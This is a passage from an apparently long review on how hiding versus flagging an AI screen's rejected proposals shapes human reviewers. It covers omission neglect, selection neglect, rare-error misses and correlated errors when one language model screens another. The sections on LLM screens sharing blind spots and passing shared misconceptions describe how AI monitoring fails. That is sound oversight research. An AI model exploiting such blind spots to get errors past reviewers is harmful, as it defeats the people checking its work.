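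Pennycook and colleagues raise a similar concern about news. Fact-checkers mostly put warnings on blatant fabrications, so stories without warnings may gain credibility even when they are slanted or misleading. In the hospital, a note reading "dose and allergies checked, frequency not checked" would be more useful than a tick.

Under filtering, the pharmacist sees only proposals that have passed the screen, so all of them are implicitly cleared, whereas under annotation only the unflagged ones are. If she knows about the filter and it checks every proposal, she should again put the chance of harm at 2.4%. But she no longer sees the flagged proposals, which might have shown her what the screen can recognise. Under annotation, a pharmacist who has seen hundreds of flags about doses and none about frequency could work out that she has to check frequency herself.

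Neither headline experiment tested removal. A future version could delete twelve of the false headlines instead of stamping them, tell half the participants about the deletion, and measure how willing each half is to share the four false headlines that remain.

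## How people judge when options have been left out

Under silent filtering, the pharmacist has to allow for proposals she has never seen. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this, using diagrams of possible causes, numbers drawn by a computer, and games in which one player can withhold information from another. People tend to adjust too little for what they haven't been shown, and many don't adjust for it at all.

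### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the problem using a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers use to assess complex systems. It begins with a failure, in this case a car that won't start, and branches into possible causes. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also listed specific causes, such as lights left on, cold weather and a loose or broken fan belt under the battery branch. A seventh branch, "All Other Problems", covered everything else.

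The same researchers described the method and results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). College students considered trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many delays in every 100 fell under each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Every tree kept the catch-all branch, and the researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

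Deleting a branch from the diagram doesn't stop cars from failing for that reason, so its share of the failures should move to the catch-all branch. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition system, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to the catch-all. Students whose diagram left out starting, ignition and mischief should therefore have given the catch-all 46.8%, the sum of all four, but they gave it 14.0%.

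| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief (29 students) | No battery, fuel or engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
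| Correct figure for "all other" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

In the first shortened tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, and only 6.2 of those points (16%) went to the catch-all branch. In the second, 14.9 of 53.3 points (28%) did. In both trees, the rest went to the remaining branches.

Someone who completely forgot the missing causes would scale up the remaining answers until they added up to 100%. The branches left in the first shortened tree totaled 61.1% in the full tree, so this person would give the battery 26.4 / 61.1, or 43.2%, and the catch-all 12.8%. The students gave the battery 43.2% and the catch-all 14.0%. On average, then, they answered almost as if starters and ignition systems never failed.

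A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. If the same happens in a hospital, a filter that removes whole classes of error could lead the pharmacist to underestimate the total risk and misjudge where it comes from.

Experience did not help much. Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the test with professional mechanics who had worked for about 15 years on average. Judging by the 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the catch-all should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1% in the first shortened tree, but the 16 who saw that tree gave it only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people.

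Expertise probably reduces the bias without removing it. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the catch-all, compared with 16% for the students, but the groups of mechanics were tiny, so the difference could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

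### A penicillin missing from the menu

The closest parallel in the hospital is the case where the screen removes the penicillin from the menu of four antibiotics without notice. Suppose the penicillin, allergies aside, has a 40% chance of being the best drug for this patient, the other three have a combined 50% chance, and some drug that was never on the menu has a 10% chance.

If the allergy entry is wrong, the chance that the best drug is missing from the pharmacist's list is now 50%. If the allergy is real, the penicillin is no longer a candidate, and the chance is 10 / 60, or about 17%. In the example with 1,000 proposals, 53% of the proposals the screen treated as concerning were false alarms. If that rate also holds here, the right answer is a weighted average of the two chances, about 34%.

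A pharmacist who reassigned as little of the missing probability as the first group of students would put the chance at about 16%. One who did as well as the mechanics would put it at about 26%. The 16% estimate would be almost exactly right if the screen never made a mistake.

The fault tree and the hospital differ in why options were removed. The experimenters deleted branches for reasons unrelated to cars, so ignoring a missing branch was an error. But a risk screen removes a drug because something about it looks dangerous, so ignoring that drug is often right. If nine in ten of the screen's removals were correct, the chance of a better drug off the list would be only 20%, and even the students' habits would do little harm. The fault-tree result is therefore most worrying for screens with many false alarms.

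### Why people underweight missing causes

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is *availability*, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page may not come to mind at all. The second is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. If the diagram has no branch for the starting system, someone who thinks of a bad connection between the battery and the starter could count it under the battery. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes.

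To separate these, the researchers varied how credible the story behind the diagram was and looked separately at which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into branches. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood and that ambiguity can make the problem worse.

The explanations call for different remedies. If the pharmacist doesn't think of penicillin, a prompt to consider other drugs could be enough. If she thinks of it but assumes that a list approved by the clinical safety committee would have included any suitable drug, the prompt won't help. She needs to know that the screen removed something. The list's credibility may well matter more in a hospital than in a laboratory, because the people behind it really are experts.

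There is some evidence that prompting people to think of missing causes helps. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found in 1988 that professional managers showed the same bias as the students, and that it shrank when the managers came up with more causes themselves.

But asking for too many causes may backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked for more reasons for a failure gave a lower share to the catch-all than people asked for fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and people seem to have taken this as a sign that other causes were rare. In further experiments, this feeling of difficulty swayed people who knew little about the subject, while people who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

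The two results don't necessarily conflict, since thinking of a few causes could be better than either thinking of none or straining to think of many. A hospital could apply this by asking reviewers to name one drug that isn't on the menu. An experienced pharmacist could probably list several without harm, but a trainee who struggled to name a fifth might conclude that the menu was complete.

### Which omissions people notice

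People do notice some omissions. Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh (2022), in *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger*, showed 150 US residents diagrams of what causes things such as grey hair. Some diagrams were complete. Others left out either the cause mentioned most often in a pilot survey (ageing, for grey hair) or the one mentioned least often (illness).

Participants rated their trust in the complete diagrams at 4.27 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. Trust fell to 3.95 when the diagrams left out the expected cause, but rose to 4.50 when they left out the unexpected one. Ratings of how well the diagram fitted what people already knew, and of how well they could explain it to a friend, followed the same pattern.

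If pharmacists react similarly, a pharmacist would think the menu looked wrong if the standard treatment for an infection were removed, and she might go looking for the missing drug. She would not notice the removal of a treatment she would never have thought of, and the menu could even look better to her without it. This is a fairly serious objection to silently filtering menus, because the AI adds most to what she already knows when it makes a correct suggestion that is unfamiliar to her. A screen may also be more likely to mark unfamiliar suggestions as concerning, since many rules and models treat unusual doses and combinations as suspicious.

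The differences in the ratings were small, though, and participants in that experiment did not use the diagrams to make decisions. They already had beliefs about grey hair, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who have no prior expectations.

Participants later saw each missing cause and chose a reason for its absence. Few thought that the cause was unimportant (8% of answers for expected causes and 11% for unexpected ones). They more often attributed the omission to the complexity of the subject. For expected causes, they blamed a gap in the author's knowledge in 29% of answers. A pharmacist who noticed that penicillin was missing might similarly blame a gap in the generator's knowledge, when the generator had proposed the drug and the screen had removed it. She would then trust the generator less because of the screen's mistake.

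### Treating a selected sample as complete

The students with the shortened tree gave too little weight to causes they weren't shown. *Selection neglect* is a different mistake, in which people know that a rule selected the evidence they see but still treat it as typical. A pharmacist makes the first mistake if she doesn't think of penicillin, and the second if she knows about the filter but concludes from her filtered list that the generator is rarely wrong.

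Enke designed an experiment to isolate selection neglect. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the six numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then chose which other numbers to show based on that guess. If the participant had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number over 100, and added lower ones only if needed to reach a minimum of three.

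Suppose the first number is 130, the participant guesses "above", and the other five are 110, 150, 70, 50 and 90. The computer shows 110, 150 and one of the low numbers, say 70. The four visible numbers average 115. But the participant knows that both missing numbers are below 100, and such numbers average 70. Using 70 for each missing number gives (460 + 140) / 6 = 100, which is the true average in this case.

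Participants knew the whole procedure and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. A comparison group had the same information, except that the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Both groups should therefore have given the same estimates, but those who had to work out the missing numbers gave estimates that were biased towards the numbers on their screens.

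People tended to allow for the missing options either fully or not at all. For 60% of participants, the most typical answer was either fully correct or the plain average of the visible numbers. Among those with a stable way of answering, 87% fell exactly into one of these two groups. A hospital that measured only its pharmacists' average estimate could wrongly conclude that everyone was slightly biased, when some were reasoning correctly and others were ignoring the filter.

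Further versions of the experiment suggest that the missing numbers often don't come to mind. In one version, the computer hid numbers at random, so nobody had to correct for selection, but many participants still averaged only the numbers they could see. In two other versions, every missing number had to be a 70 if the participant had guessed "above", so the missing numbers were equally easy to fill in. One of these versions showed awkward numbers such as 104, 128 and 136, while the other showed only 70s and 130s. Participants who saw the awkward numbers neglected the missing ones more, even though they spent longer on the task.

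This suggests that a pharmacist with a long list of complicated cases will think less about what the filter removed than one with a short list of simple cases. Extra time might not help if she spends it on the proposals she can see.

Reminding participants on the screen to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see reduced neglect by about half, but the rest remained even though they knew the selection rule exactly. The students with the shortened trees had also been warned, though only vaguely, that the list was probably incomplete. Telling reviewers that the system has withheld something may therefore help, but only partly.

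### When neglect does harm

A pharmacist who completely ignored the removed proposals would estimate the generator's error rate at 2.4%, the rate on her list, when it is actually 10%. If a reminder closed half of that gap, she would estimate 6.2%.

This misjudgement does no harm in most of her daily work, because she only has to judge the proposals that reach her. A pharmacist who knew that the generator was wrong 10% of the time but forgot about the screen would be more suspicious of those proposals than she needed to be.

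The misjudgement matters when someone uses the generator without the screen. If the screen fails and the hospital sends all the proposals straight to the pharmacists, they will face four times as many errors per proposal as they expect from experience. The misjudgement could also affect their advice if the hospital asks them whether to buy the generator for a clinic that has no screen.

A better screen makes this mistake larger. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' outcomes, and the bias was worse when the others were more sophisticated. This may be because skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the outcomes people see are better than the average project's would be. In the hospital, a screen that catches half of the harmful proposals leaves the pharmacist with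 a list that is 5.8% harmful, and one that catches 95% leaves her with a list that is 0.6% harmful, although the generator's error rate is 10% in both cases.

Enke's participants had some disadvantages compared with a pharmacist. They worked with abstract numbers in a single session, whereas she has months to get to know the system. But they knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them, and she probably doesn't know what the filter removes or how often it is wrong. If the filtering is silent, her months of experience don't correct this, because every list she sees has passed through the same filter.

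### Silence as bad news

Economic theory gives a reason to expect that withholding information shouldn't fool anyone. Paul Milgrom's 1981 argument for this concerns a seller who knows how good a product is, can prove it at no cost, and wants buyers to think well of it.

Suppose five vendors sell AI systems whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a hospital pays more for a system it believes to be better. Each vendor can publish its true score or say nothing. If all stay silent, the hospital assumes the average, 3, so the vendor with the best system gains by publishing its 5. The silent vendors then average 2.5, so the vendor with a 4 publishes too. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the vendor with a 3 publishes, and then the vendor with a 2 does the same. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from publishing, so a hospital that follows this reasoning treats silence as proof of a 1.

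In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to act on what the senders told them. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, so senders benefited from withholding it. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, which suggests that they knew they would benefit.

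Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. A pharmacist whose list is silently filtered doesn't get it either, because she never learns which blanks on it came from removed proposals. An article on VoxEU, a website for economic policy research, concluded that policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence". For a pharmacist, that could mean a regular report of what the screen removed and whether those removals were correct.

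The theory applies quite well to buying an AI system. A vendor that sells a generator with a built-in screen can truthfully advertise that only 2.4% of the proposals its users see are harmful, without disclosing how many the screen removes. By Milgrom's reasoning, a hospital should assume the worst about any figure the vendor could have published but didn't. The experiment suggests that many hospitals will be too trusting, so they should ask how many proposals the screen removes before they buy.

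It applies less well to the pharmacist's list, because she can't tell whether there was anything to withhold. Suppose the hospital has 4,000 patients and the generator makes one proposal each for 1,000 of them. The screen removes 170, so 3,170 patients have no visible proposal. The chance that the screen removed a proposal for a randomly chosen patient in this group is 170 / 3,170, or 5.4%. Since 90 of the removed proposals were sound, she would have to examine about 35 of these patients to find one who had lost a good recommendation, so even a perfectly rational pharmacist would ignore most of the blanks.

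The number of options shown can reveal that one has been filtered out. If a pharmacist knows that the generator always offers four antibiotics and she sees three, she can work out that the filter removed one, even if nobody tells her. She loses this clue if the system fills the gap with the generator's fifth choice. Designers might do that just to keep the display tidy, without realising that it makes the filter harder to detect.

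Full scepticism would also be the wrong response to a missing antibiotic. Milgrom's reader assumes that whatever is missing is as bad as it could be, because the sender would have shown anything better. A risk screen does not withhold proposals for this reason, and in the running example it removes more sound proposals than harmful ones. A fully sceptical pharmacist who noticed that penicillin was missing would assume it was dangerous and make the same wrong choice as a colleague who had never thought of it.

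### An early suggestion in flight planning

Seeing one option may also keep people from considering others. In a 1994 study of flight planning, Layton, Smith and McCoy found that an early suggestion from a computer limited the alternatives planners explored. This narrowing came from what the computer showed, so annotation could cause it too.

When an AI recommends several options, either filtering or flagging could narrow the reviewer's search. If a filter removes three of four antibiotics, a pharmacist sees only one suggestion and may not look for alternatives, although a well-designed shortlist can improve decisions. If the system flags risky drugs instead, she sees all four, but if a flagged drug is at the top of the list, she could spend her time deciding whether the flag is right instead of comparing the other three. Filtering out that drug might then widen her search, as long as the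 system doesn't put another suggestion in its place.

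## Why reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, and it is the best reason to expect a filter to make the pharmacist worse at catching the errors it lets through. Filtering cuts the harmful share of her list from 10% to 2.4%, so she reads many more sound proposals between harmful ones.

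Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to decide that a display contained no tool when tools were rare. Training doesn't seem to prevent this effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in airport staff, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists and for drivers watching for hazards.

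### How rarity moves the threshold

A reviewer can miss more errors without getting worse at recognising them. *Signal detection theory*, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, explains how. Suppose that each proposal gives the pharmacist an impression of how wrong it looks, which she could score as a number. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for sound proposals and another centred on a higher value, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), for harmful ones. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and they overlap because some sound proposals look odd and some harmful ones look normal. The larger *d′* is, the better she can tell sound proposals from harmful ones.

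She rejects a proposal when her impression is above some threshold *k*. If she raises *k*, she rejects fewer sound proposals and misses more harmful ones. Let *u* again be the cost of rejecting a sound proposal, *v* the cost of approving a harmful one, and *p* the harmful share of her list. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*k* = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) · ln[(1 − *p*)*u* / (*p·v*)].

*k* rises as *p* falls. The table shows the formula's results for the example with 1,000 proposals, using *d′* = 2, *u* = 1 and *v* = 9.

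| List the pharmacist reads | Harmful share | Best threshold *k* | Harmful proposals missed | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 proposals | 10% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| The 830 that a filter leaves | 2.4% | 1.75 | 40% | 4% |
| The 170 left after automatic approval of the rest | 47% | −0.04 | 2% | 52% |

Her ability to tell sound proposals from harmful ones is the same in all three rows. In the last row, the 20 errors that the screen passes never reach her. The higher threshold on the filtered list is right if a harmful approval is 9 times as bad as a wrong rejection, because she wrongly rejects about 96 fewer sound proposals for every 5 extra harmful ones she approves. If a harmful approval is really 50 times as bad and she still treats it as 9 times as bad, her threshold is too high.

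Experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches for rare targets and searches where about half of the trials had a target. Rarity raised people's thresholds by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while *d′* did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because some weak results went unpublished. The smallest drop in prevalence was 25 percentage points, so none of the comparisons resembles the pharmacist's drop from 10% to 2.4%. Her threshold should, by the formula, move about a third as far as it would for a drop from 50% to 1%.

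Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, for how long to search before giving up. A pharmacist who has found nothing wrong in thirty charts may check the dose and never open the kidney results. Researchers disagree about how much this threshold matters. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that it does not explain the effect in dynamic search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions might help the pharmacist more than advice to be suspicious.

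The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Some classification experiments without this feedback find the opposite effect, in which people widen a category as its members become rarer. With that effect, a pharmacist who no longer sees tenfold overdoses might start rejecting doses that are only slightly high. She seldom learns how a single decision turned out, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the shift she would show.

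### Cancers hidden in routine screening

The most realistic test comes from breast screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years. Some of the cancers were on older images that radiologists had originally read as normal, although the disease was visible in hindsight. Over nine months, the researchers added all 100 cases, under fictitious names, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added the cases slowly enough that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

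The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false alarm rate was lower in routine work (20% against 27%), though that difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Evans and colleagues admit that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The researchers argue that motivation should therefore have been higher in the clinic, which would lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers there, the opposite of what the study found. An ideal experiment would change only prevalence, but that is impossible because radiologists would notice if a tenth of their screening patients suddenly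 had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of normal images. The researchers also couldn't control who read which case in the clinic, and only one radiologist read each, so they had to treat the whole practice as a single reader. The six radiologists who took part in both phases showed a similar pattern, but with fewer readings.

A change of threshold alone doesn't fully explain these figures. Under the signal detection model, *d′* is about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the readers may also have been slightly better at telling cancers from normal cases in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

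Evans and colleagues think that caution about reporting rare things is usually sensible, but may not be when the rare thing is a cancer. The same applies to a fatal dose. A hospital should expect a filter to have a smaller effect than the study found, because cancers were about fifty times as common in the laboratory as in the clinic, while harmful proposals are only about four times as common on the full list as on the filtered one.

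### Blood cells and majority votes

When errors are rare, a hospital that takes a majority vote among several reviewers can miss more of them than if it relied on one. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. The experimenters told the students before each block what share of the cells were blasts, but gave them no feedback in the main part of the experiment. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Under majority voting, the miss rate rose further as the number of voters increased from one to seven.

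The reason is simple arithmetic. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability *h*, the majority catches it with probability

*h*³ + 3*h*²(1 − *h*).

When *h* is 70%, voting raises the catch rate to 78%. When *h* is 48.9%, as it was for these students, voting lowers it to about 48.4%. Voting amplifies the more common result, and these students missed the blasts slightly more often than they caught them. The hospital could avoid this problem by holding back any proposal that either of two pharmacists objected to. If each independently missed 51% of the errors, both would miss only about 26%, though together they would raise more false alarms.

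Epping and colleagues then tried several remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed a blast. The app mixed in images with known answers, which it used to give feedback and award prizes. Blasts made up 20% of these images for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

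When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate but raised false alarms, although the unlabelled images had not changed. In an earlier set of experiments, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), researchers tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

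Asking for probabilities helped groups more than individuals. With the 20% feedback images, a group of nine missed 28% of the blasts when the researchers counted yes-or-no answers, and far fewer when they averaged probabilities. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how unsure each person is, so if nine people each estimate a 45% chance of cancer, all nine vote no.

The last remedy was *recalibration*, which uses the known images to correct answers that are systematically too high or too low. If someone gives a probability *g*, the corrected probability *f* is

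ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = *α* · ln[*g* / (1 − *g*)] + *β*.

The constant *β* moves every answer up or down, and *α* makes the answers more or less extreme. When the researchers fitted these constants to each person separately, individual misses rose to around 60% in the group with 20% feedback images. When they also corrected the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%. Before this correction, the averages were far too low. In one example, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

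Having nine pharmacists review each proposal would be too expensive, but one pharmacist could estimate the probability that a proposal is harmful. The hospital could then apply its own cut-off, such as rejecting proposals with more than a 10% chance of harm if a harmful approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection. A pharmacist who answers only yes or no might approve a proposal because she thinks it is probably fine, even if the risk is above that limit.

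Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the users' labels, and the classifiers showed much the same pattern of misses. If a hospital trains its screen on its pharmacists' decisions, the screen could therefore pass the errors that the pharmacists tend to overlook.

### Thinned lists and enriched lists

The same screen can make reviewers miss a larger or smaller share of errors, depending on which proposals the hospital sends them. Errors become rarer among the proposals they review if the screen removes suspected errors first, and more common if it automatically approves proposals that look safe.

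*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used screening mammograms from 758 women at a Swedish hospital, half of whom had cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of these exams in the original screening, where cancer was rare. Three radiologists who read them for the study, without knowing how many of the women had cancer, flagged 59%. In both settings, two people read each exam, and a flag from either led to a discussion about whether to recall the woman.

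| After discussion | Original screening | Enriched list |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 61% | 81% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98% | 67% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study readers gradually realised how common cancer was and lowered their thresholds without meaning to. That probably explains part of the change, but the study readers were also different people from the original readers and had no earlier images or patient histories to consult. In the signal detection model, *d′* fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, which means the study readers were also much worse at telling the two groups apart, perhaps because they lacked that information.

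When the readers reread the exams with marks from an AI system set up for ordinary screening, they flagged only 46%. The marks apparently moved the readers' threshold back towards the AI's, which suggests that a screen's flags can affect how suspicious reviewers are.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the reverse on a low-risk list, where radiologists would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Their experiment didn't test a low-risk list, which is the case that resembles a filter.

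### Errors that the generator and the screen share

A filter removes the errors it can recognise, so the ones it leaves may be harder to spot as well as rarer. If *d′* is 1 for these errors instead of 2, the pharmacist would miss 50% of them with her threshold at 1.00 and 77% with the filtered list's threshold of 1.75.

This extra difficulty gives little reason to prefer either flags or filters, because the same 20 uncaught errors reach the reviewer under both. The higher threshold raises her miss rate by 24 percentage points when *d′* is 2 and by 27 points when it is 1. Difficult errors are mainly a reason to doubt that human review can make up for what the screen misses.

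A language model that screens another language model's proposals may miss errors because it has the same misconceptions. Suppose 30 of 100 harmful proposals come from shared misconceptions, and the screen catches 12 of those and 68 of the other 70. It catches 80% overall, but 18 of the 20 harmful proposals it misses come from shared misconceptions.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model to mark another's work, it accepted wrong answers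 that it would also have given.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared specialised classifiers with language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. When a classifier called Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated these errors too. Some of the "errors" may only reflect conventions that the human raters followed but never wrote down, so the 96.0% figure could overstate how often the models are wrong together.

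Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so a screen that flagged any disagreement would catch most errors, presumably along with many false alarms. It would still miss errors when all the models gave the same wrong answer. In a chemistry example from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), all four models on a panel followed the same convention and gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

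Most of these figures describe only cases where both models are wrong, but a hospital needs to know how many of the generator's errors the screen passes. Two models could rarely fail on the same case, yet always choose the same wrong answer when they do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three leading models made fairly different errors when they checked the work of AI agents, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Overlap seems to depend heavily on the task.

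The usual remedy is to screen with a model from a different family, as the browser tool in *Safety Nudges* does by default. In a study of 37 models, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that checking improved results most when the checker came from another family. When more capable models checked their own answers or those of closely related models, they were more likely to accept wrong ones.

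Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that two judges from different families, Qwen and Gemma, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Two Qwen models of different sizes had less similar errors. A hospital would have to measure the overlap in errors on its own proposals.

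The pharmacist may not share a misconception that two models share, so she may still catch an error such as the daily methotrexate order. But the testers in Anthropic's coding study were worse at spotting the dangerous commands that the automatic check missed than those it caught.

Flags may not help the reviewer much with these errors either. If the screen catches careless slips but misses shared misconceptions, she will learn little about those misconceptions from the flagged proposals.

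### Whether flags have the same effect

With annotation, 10% of the whole list is still harmful, but only 2.4% of the unflagged proposals are, the same share as on the filtered list. A pharmacist who followed the formula would use one threshold for flagged proposals and a much higher one for the rest, and she would miss as many of the unflagged errors as she would under filtering. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful proposals would get through if *d′* were 2 for all of them.

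| How the pharmacist reads the list | Threshold for flagged proposals | Threshold for unflagged proposals | Harmful proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation, flags make no difference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9 |
| Annotation, a separate threshold for each group | −0.04 | 1.75 | 9.7 |
| Annotation, stricter on flagged proposals and no laxer on the rest | −0.04 | 1.00 | 4.8 |
| Filtering | – | 1.75 | 8.0 |

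Flags stop more harmful proposals than a filter only in the third row, where the pharmacist takes flags seriously without relaxing when there isn't one. (Annotation also saves some of the 90 sound proposals that a filter would lose.)

Experiments on visual search give conflicting hints about which row is realistic. People miss more targets when they get a cue that a target is unlikely, whatever the overall rate of targets. A missing flag is such a cue, which points to the second row. But in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult* (Son, Park and Hyun, 2016), people alternated between two searches, one of which had a target on 10%, 50% or 90% of trials. The rate of targets in that search affected how they performed on the other one when the items in the two looked alike. Flagged and unflagged proposals look alike apart from the flag, so frequent errors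 among the flagged ones might keep the pharmacist suspicious of the others.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at images, whereas the pharmacist reads a text proposal that she can compare with a chart. An error may be obvious once she has opened the allergy record. With *d′* at 4, the drop in faulty proposals from 10% to 2.4% would raise her miss rate only from about 2% to 5%. For errors like these, rarity would matter mainly because it would make her less likely to open the record.

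A hospital could test this by giving three groups of pharmacists the same 830 unflagged proposals. The first group would also see the 170 flagged proposals, the second would see 170 extra sound proposals, and the third would see nothing more. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of seeing flagged errors when the workload is the same, and comparing the last two would show the effect of a longer list.

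The effect of filtering on reviewers may depend on whether they adjust to how often errors occur overall or to how often each kind occurs. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, apparently because they adjusted to how often each item appeared. If pharmacists do the same, a screen that removes overdoses but doesn't check dosing frequency won't make them worse at noticing a wrong dosing frequency, because that error will be about as rare as before.

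## When removing options improves decisions, and what it costs

If a system removes wrong antibiotics from a pharmacist's list and keeps the right one, she can't pick those wrong ones, her decision is easier, and she doesn't have to work out when to trust the AI. Flagging risky options leaves that judgement to her, and people often make it badly. Prescribers at Brigham and Women's Hospital, for example, overrode the majority of their most severe drug warnings.

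In several experiments, people made better decisions when a system limited their options. The best evidence comes from experiments with shortlists whose designers set a limit in advance on how often the right answer may be missing.

### How to build a shortlist with a known error rate

A *prediction set* is a shortlist of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Designers usually build one by *conformal prediction*, a method that works on top of an ordinary classifier, a program that assigns a probability to each possible answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, use a standard version with four steps:

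1. Collect a *calibration set* of *n* past cases with known right answers.
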